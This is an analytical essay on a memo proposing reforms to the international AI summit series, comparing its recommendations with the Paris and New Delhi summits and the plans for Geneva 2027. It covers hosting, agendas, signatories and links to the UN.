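The memo is inconsistent about whether annual summits would be a change. The executive summary advises governments to "maintain" an annual format, while the chapter on frequency describes summits every six months as current practice. The actual gaps were just over six months between Bletchley and Seoul and nearly nine between Seoul and Paris.

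### One cycle, from bid to handover

To see how the parts would work together, suppose the system is running and Asia-Pacific's turn to host comes in June 2030.

Suppose Singapore and Australia bid in June 2028, and the Track 1 countries choose Singapore. The memo gives no voting rule. If each member had one vote, the EU and its five member states on the suggested list would hold six of the 16 votes, which the others might not accept. When the 2028 summit closes, Singapore would join the troika as the 2030 host, alongside the hosts of 2028 and 2029. The two-year notice would let Singapore watch a full year of preparation before its own begins.

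Over the next two years, the Track 1 steering committee updates the roadmap with expert advice. Suppose it puts testing models before release on the Track 1 agenda for 2030, and Singapore chooses AI in health care for Track 2. Singapore invites a wider group of countries to Track 2, some of them at the committee's suggestion. The core team supplies the records of earlier summits, and Singapore appoints the rest of the staff. The chapter on hosting also mentions a "steering group" that works with past, present and future hosts, but it is unclear whether this is the troika, the committee or another body.

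The core group holds its interim meeting in early 2030, and Singapore chooses whether to host it, hold it online or hold it elsewhere. Officials check what countries and companies have done since the last summit and begin work on a joint text about testing.

The committee and the host could come into conflict at the summit itself, because the committee controls the Track 1 agenda but the host has "final authority" over the summit's deliverables. If Singapore thought the text on testing would upset an important trading partner, it could presumably allow the discussion and leave the text out of the results. The other members could protest, or publish the text on their own. One could defend this rule on the grounds that countries might not agree to host without it. But the committee can then guarantee only a discussion, not an outcome, so much of the promised continuity would still depend on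 who was hosting.

Afterwards, Singapore stays in the troika for another year as the previous host and follows a standard handover procedure. The core team files the new commitments for the next interim meeting. The team can remind people of what they promised, but the memo doesn't assign anyone to judge whether they did it.

### The order of the reforms

Velasco and colleagues propose a three-stage timetable. In the first six months, governments would designate hosts for the next three summits and begin to establish the secretariat. Between six and 12 months, they would formalise the rules on participation, start coordinated succession, create standard handover procedures and set up regular contact with the UN. After a year, they would evaluate the new structure, consider whether it needed more support, and review its long-term priorities.

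The order is odd because Track 1 is supposed to elect the hosts, but the timetable calls for three hosts before the participation rules have established who belongs to it. Governments would also start building the secretariat before they knew which countries would share its costs. The easiest fix is for the existing participants to agree informally on the first three hosts as a transitional arrangement, and for Track 1 to elect the fourth. With annual summits, though, the first summit with an elected host would then be more than three years away.

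## How Paris, New Delhi and the plans for Geneva compare with the proposal

Since Velasco and colleagues wrote the memo, summits have taken place in Paris and New Delhi, and the Swiss government has published its plans for Geneva. Governments have done part of what the memo recommends, but not necessarily because of it. Some of the overlap, such as choosing hosts from different regions, is normal practice in rotating forums. The table compares events with the memo's central recommendation, a focus on advanced AI, and with its six more specific ones.

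| Recommendation | What governments did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on advanced AI | Widened the agenda in Paris and agreed on a text in New Delhi that does not mention frontier AI | No |
| Two tracks of participants | Opened the summits to many more countries and people, without a standing core group | Track 2 only |
| Hosts elected two years ahead, with regional rotation | Announced hosts through 2028, from alternating regions, with no published procedure | Partial |
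| Annual summits with interim meetings | Scheduled one summit per calendar year from 2025 to 2027, with no sign of interim meetings | Partial |
| A small core team that outlasts each host | Left each host to build its own team | No |
| A shared agenda for several years | Cooperated in pairs, but let each host choose its themes | Mostly no |
| Regular contact with the UN and the AISI Network | Supported a new UN dialogue, but left the network out of both declarations | Partial |

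### Advanced AI in the declarations

At the Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed a joint statement. In the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, they praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and note the voluntary commitments that came out of them. But the only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", and they make no promise about the most capable systems. In a commentary for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh accused the summit of a turn to "boosterism".

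China signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, as The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025). The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Of the 16 members that the memo suggests for Track 1, all signed except the United States, which has most of the leading developers, and the United Kingdom, which started the summit series.

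A year later in New Delhi, all 16 endorsed the final declaration, as did Russia, Iran and Israel. The Indian embassy in Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian reference site Vikaspedia, gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration. In the closest passage, on "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. This wording may have been a concession to secure the American signature, since Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, but the text alone can't settle that. New Delhi is evidence that the memo's proposed Track 1 members can all sign one document,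 but not that they could sign one on Track 1's own subject.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta joined four Indian firms in signing the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts these among the summit's few tangible outputs. The firms promised to share anonymised insights into how people use AI and to improve testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. Both pledges are useful, and the testing has some bearing on safety, because a model that behaves well in English may behave worse in Hindi. The Seoul commitments had covered catastrophic risk, but neither of these pledges does, and *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the change a retreat.

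The same analysis notes that the official texts had little in common with what company leaders were saying at the summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away and proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence might arrive within five years. Governments heard these forecasts and then endorsed a declaration that contained nothing about such systems, which is odd even if one doubts both forecasts.

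Geneva may move back a little towards the summits' original subject. In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities. One is AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the other is "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Safety is back in the wording, but "use" suggests a focus on the people and organisations that apply AI rather than those that build the most powerful models. The announcement does not mention advanced or frontier AI. The second priority is broad enough that it could cover a session on dangerous capabilities or one on chatbots in schools.

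### A much larger Track 2

Bletchley had about 150 participants. Paris drew people from more than 100 countries, and New Delhi was open to the general public. Published attendance figures for New Delhi range from 300,000 to 600,000, so they probably don't all count the same thing. Attendees told NBC News (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, 2026) that the event was accessible to far more people than earlier summits but had fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy. At least 20 heads of state and government still came.

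The closest equivalent to Track 1 since Seoul was a working group that prepared for the Paris summit. Abhishek Singh of the Indian government and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry chaired it. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations for seven months. Its size, duration and inclusion of companies were close to what Velasco and colleagues proposed, and it also included civil society, which their proposal did not. But its job was to map the whole field of AI governance, from technical standards to ethics guidelines, and it was set up to prepare for only one summit. India later set up its own working groups.

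In effect, the summits have become Track 2, with no Track 1 alongside it.

### When the hosts were known

At the close of the Paris summit, India offered to host the next one, which took place about a year later. Switzerland took longer to go from interest to decision. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, raised the possibility in Paris. The Swiss Federal Council announced its plan to host on 25 June 2025 and said it expected no additional cost to the federal budget. In January 2026 it confirmed in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it wanted to host, but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. President Guy Parmelin announced there on 19 February that Switzerland would host, 16 months before the Geneva summit.

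Parmelin also said that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026; Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). In April 2026, Hickok and colleagues wrote that the Emirates had announced it would co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but that this was unconfirmed. By July, Velasco and colleagues treated the hosts through 2028 as announced. The co-hosting is less certain, because the Swiss plans published in August present Geneva as a Swiss event.

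Governments therefore missed the memo's early August 2025 deadline for naming three hosts, but had them lined up about a year after the memo came out. Only the Emirates may get the two years' notice the memo recommends, if its summit takes place after mid-February 2028. The delay probably did Switzerland little harm, because Rösti had expressed interest 28 months before the Geneva summit, so Swiss officials could start preparing long before their country formally became the host.

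The hosts (Britain, South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the Emirates) alternate between Europe and Asia, though no rule requires it. No country in Africa or the Americas will have hosted by the end of 2028, and nobody has published an account of how governments chose between candidates. Hickok and colleagues object that civil society groups learn a summit's location too late to plan or raise money for it.

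### Longer gaps between summits

Each gap between summits has been longer than the one before. The first two gaps were about six and nine months. New Delhi opened 371 days after Paris, and Geneva opens on 21 June 2027, 490 days (about 16 months) after New Delhi. There is still one summit in every calendar year from 2025 to 2027, so governments are arguably following the annual format, if loosely.

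"We can't wait 12 months" between summits, Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's primary authors, said after the Paris summit in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. He argued that developers now released new models every quarter and that summits should take place every six months. The memo had recommended annual summits only about a month earlier. If developers keep to a quarterly pace, they will release about five rounds of models between New Delhi and Geneva.

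Interim meetings matter more as the gaps between summits grow. Velasco and colleagues were still arguing for "complementary technical meetings" in July 2026, so governments had evidently not adopted the idea in a form that satisfied them. Switzerland has filled part of the long wait with other events. For example, it gave a "Road to Geneva" label to the Trust Valley Days in Lausanne, where companies and researchers from the Lake Geneva region discussed digital sovereignty, security and AI governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Such events may build support for the summit at home, but they can't be used to check what governments and companies have done about their earlier promises.

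### Swiss staff, Swiss money and a Swiss agenda

In August 2026 the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the CERN physics laboratory from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. She coordinates the work, while the ministry for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations with help from the foreign and economic ministries. The government estimates that the main event will cost about six million Swiss francs. Netzwoche reported in *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) that Rösti was confident the summit would succeed despite this rather small budget.

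Gianotti is very well qualified to run a large international scientific event, but her post and the rest of the organisation belong to the Swiss government. The core team that the memo proposed to work alongside the host's staff does not exist. Sponsors are covering part of the cost, and the government has promised that they will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcomes. In any case, the government could not have used sponsorship of a single event to support a permanent office.

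There are better signs of cooperation between hosts. The Swiss government described "close collaboration" with India in preparing its bid, and Parmelin said that Switzerland looked forward to working with the Emirates. These are the three countries that would form a troika in 2027. So far, though, they seem to share experience in pairs, which helps with logistics but falls short of all three governments agreeing on a programme.

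The agenda has changed with the host. The Paris signatories planned to follow up on their commitments at events including a summit in Kigali, the World AI Conference in China and the UN's AI for Good summit, but they did not list the next summit in their own series. India organised its declaration around seven themes of its own. Switzerland announced in 2025 that it wanted to highlight international law and fundamental rights, and its ambassador Thomas Schneider promoted the Council of Europe's AI convention in New Delhi in a statement titled *From New Delhi to Geneva*. Schneider had led the negotiations on that convention, so Switzerland was bringing its own diplomatic project to the summits.

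The Oxford Martin School says in *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* that its AI Governance Initiative helped set the agenda for the Indian summit through an officially designated dialogue held beforehand. The dialogue may have informed some sessions, but it did not get advanced AI into the summit's declaration.

### The UN and the safety institutes

The UN part of the sixth recommendation has gone better than most. In Paris, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, and to avoid duplication between forums. The dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Rösti announced the dates of the Geneva summit there. Speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition of about 40 countries, Rösti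 also called for governance that involves people outside government, as Swissinfo reported in *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

The UN has taken up its share of the division of labour the memo proposed. But the summits have moved towards the same broad agenda, so the two overlap more than when the memo came out.

Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the AISI Network. The "International Network of AI for Science Institutions" in the New Delhi text is a different body, which promotes the use of AI in research. The AISI Network has also dropped "safety" from its name.

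### The case for the wider agenda

Many people would dispute that the summits have strayed from their purpose. Nidhi Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the summits as evolving from safety to diffusion, adoption and development. The Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, welcomed a shift from aspirational declarations to implementation. On this view, the early summits focused on the worries of a few rich countries, and at New Delhi, the first summit in the Global South, the rest of the world could discuss what it needed from AI.

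The lists of signatories support part of this. Three African countries agreed to the Bletchley declaration, seven signed in Paris and 12 endorsed the New Delhi text. For a government whose citizens lack affordable computing power or AI tools in their own languages, access is more pressing than American companies' risk thresholds, and such a government seems to have little reason to send a minister to a summit that ignores access.

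The claim about implementation is weaker. Under each of the seven themes in the New Delhi declaration, the endorsers take note of or recognise a voluntary initiative, such as a charter on access to AI resources or a set of principles for retraining workers. Nobody is assigned to check whether these initiatives lead to anything. Hickok and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the Indian agenda, criticise the failure to address human rights and the lack of any mechanism to track the commitments. They compare the summits to trade shows and report that the organisers kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives attended.

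The UN dialogue also complicates the argument about representation. It has brought together more countries than any AI summit, and nearly every state already belongs to the UN. The UN is therefore better able to give all countries a say on AI in general, and the summits' advantage lies elsewhere.

### What the authors concluded in 2026

In the 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues credit Paris and New Delhi with growing international engagement. But they say the series' long-term effect on policy is limited because it still relies on informal governance, agendas driven by the hosts and an ad hoc secretariat. They call for "institutional maturity" and renew their proposals for a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and two tracks.

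The proposal's description is accurate, but its diagnosis is open to doubt. Bletchley and Seoul had the same informal arrangements and produced the safety pledges that the proposal praises. Afterwards, the hosts changed, and so did what the major powers wanted. The best defence of the proposal is that informality left the summits exposed to such changes, since a committee with control of the Track 1 agenda could have kept frontier AI on it in New Delhi. That seems right about what was discussed, but a committee could not have made the United States sign a stronger text.

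### Whether another forum has taken over

Another forum might concentrate on advanced AI if the summits no longer do, but none has clearly done so. The G7 leaders' lunch with company heads left out China, and China's proposed organisation does not include the United States. Pax Silica, which India joined on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, deals with supply chains. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and could raise frontier AI there, with both China and the United States present, but it would have to persuade the group to add the subject to a full economic agenda.

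Scientists are probably doing the work closest in subject to the proposal. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* mentions an international exchange in Singapore to update shared priorities for AI safety research. Researchers there can agree on what to study, and the AISI Network can develop better tests, but neither group can commit a government to use the results.
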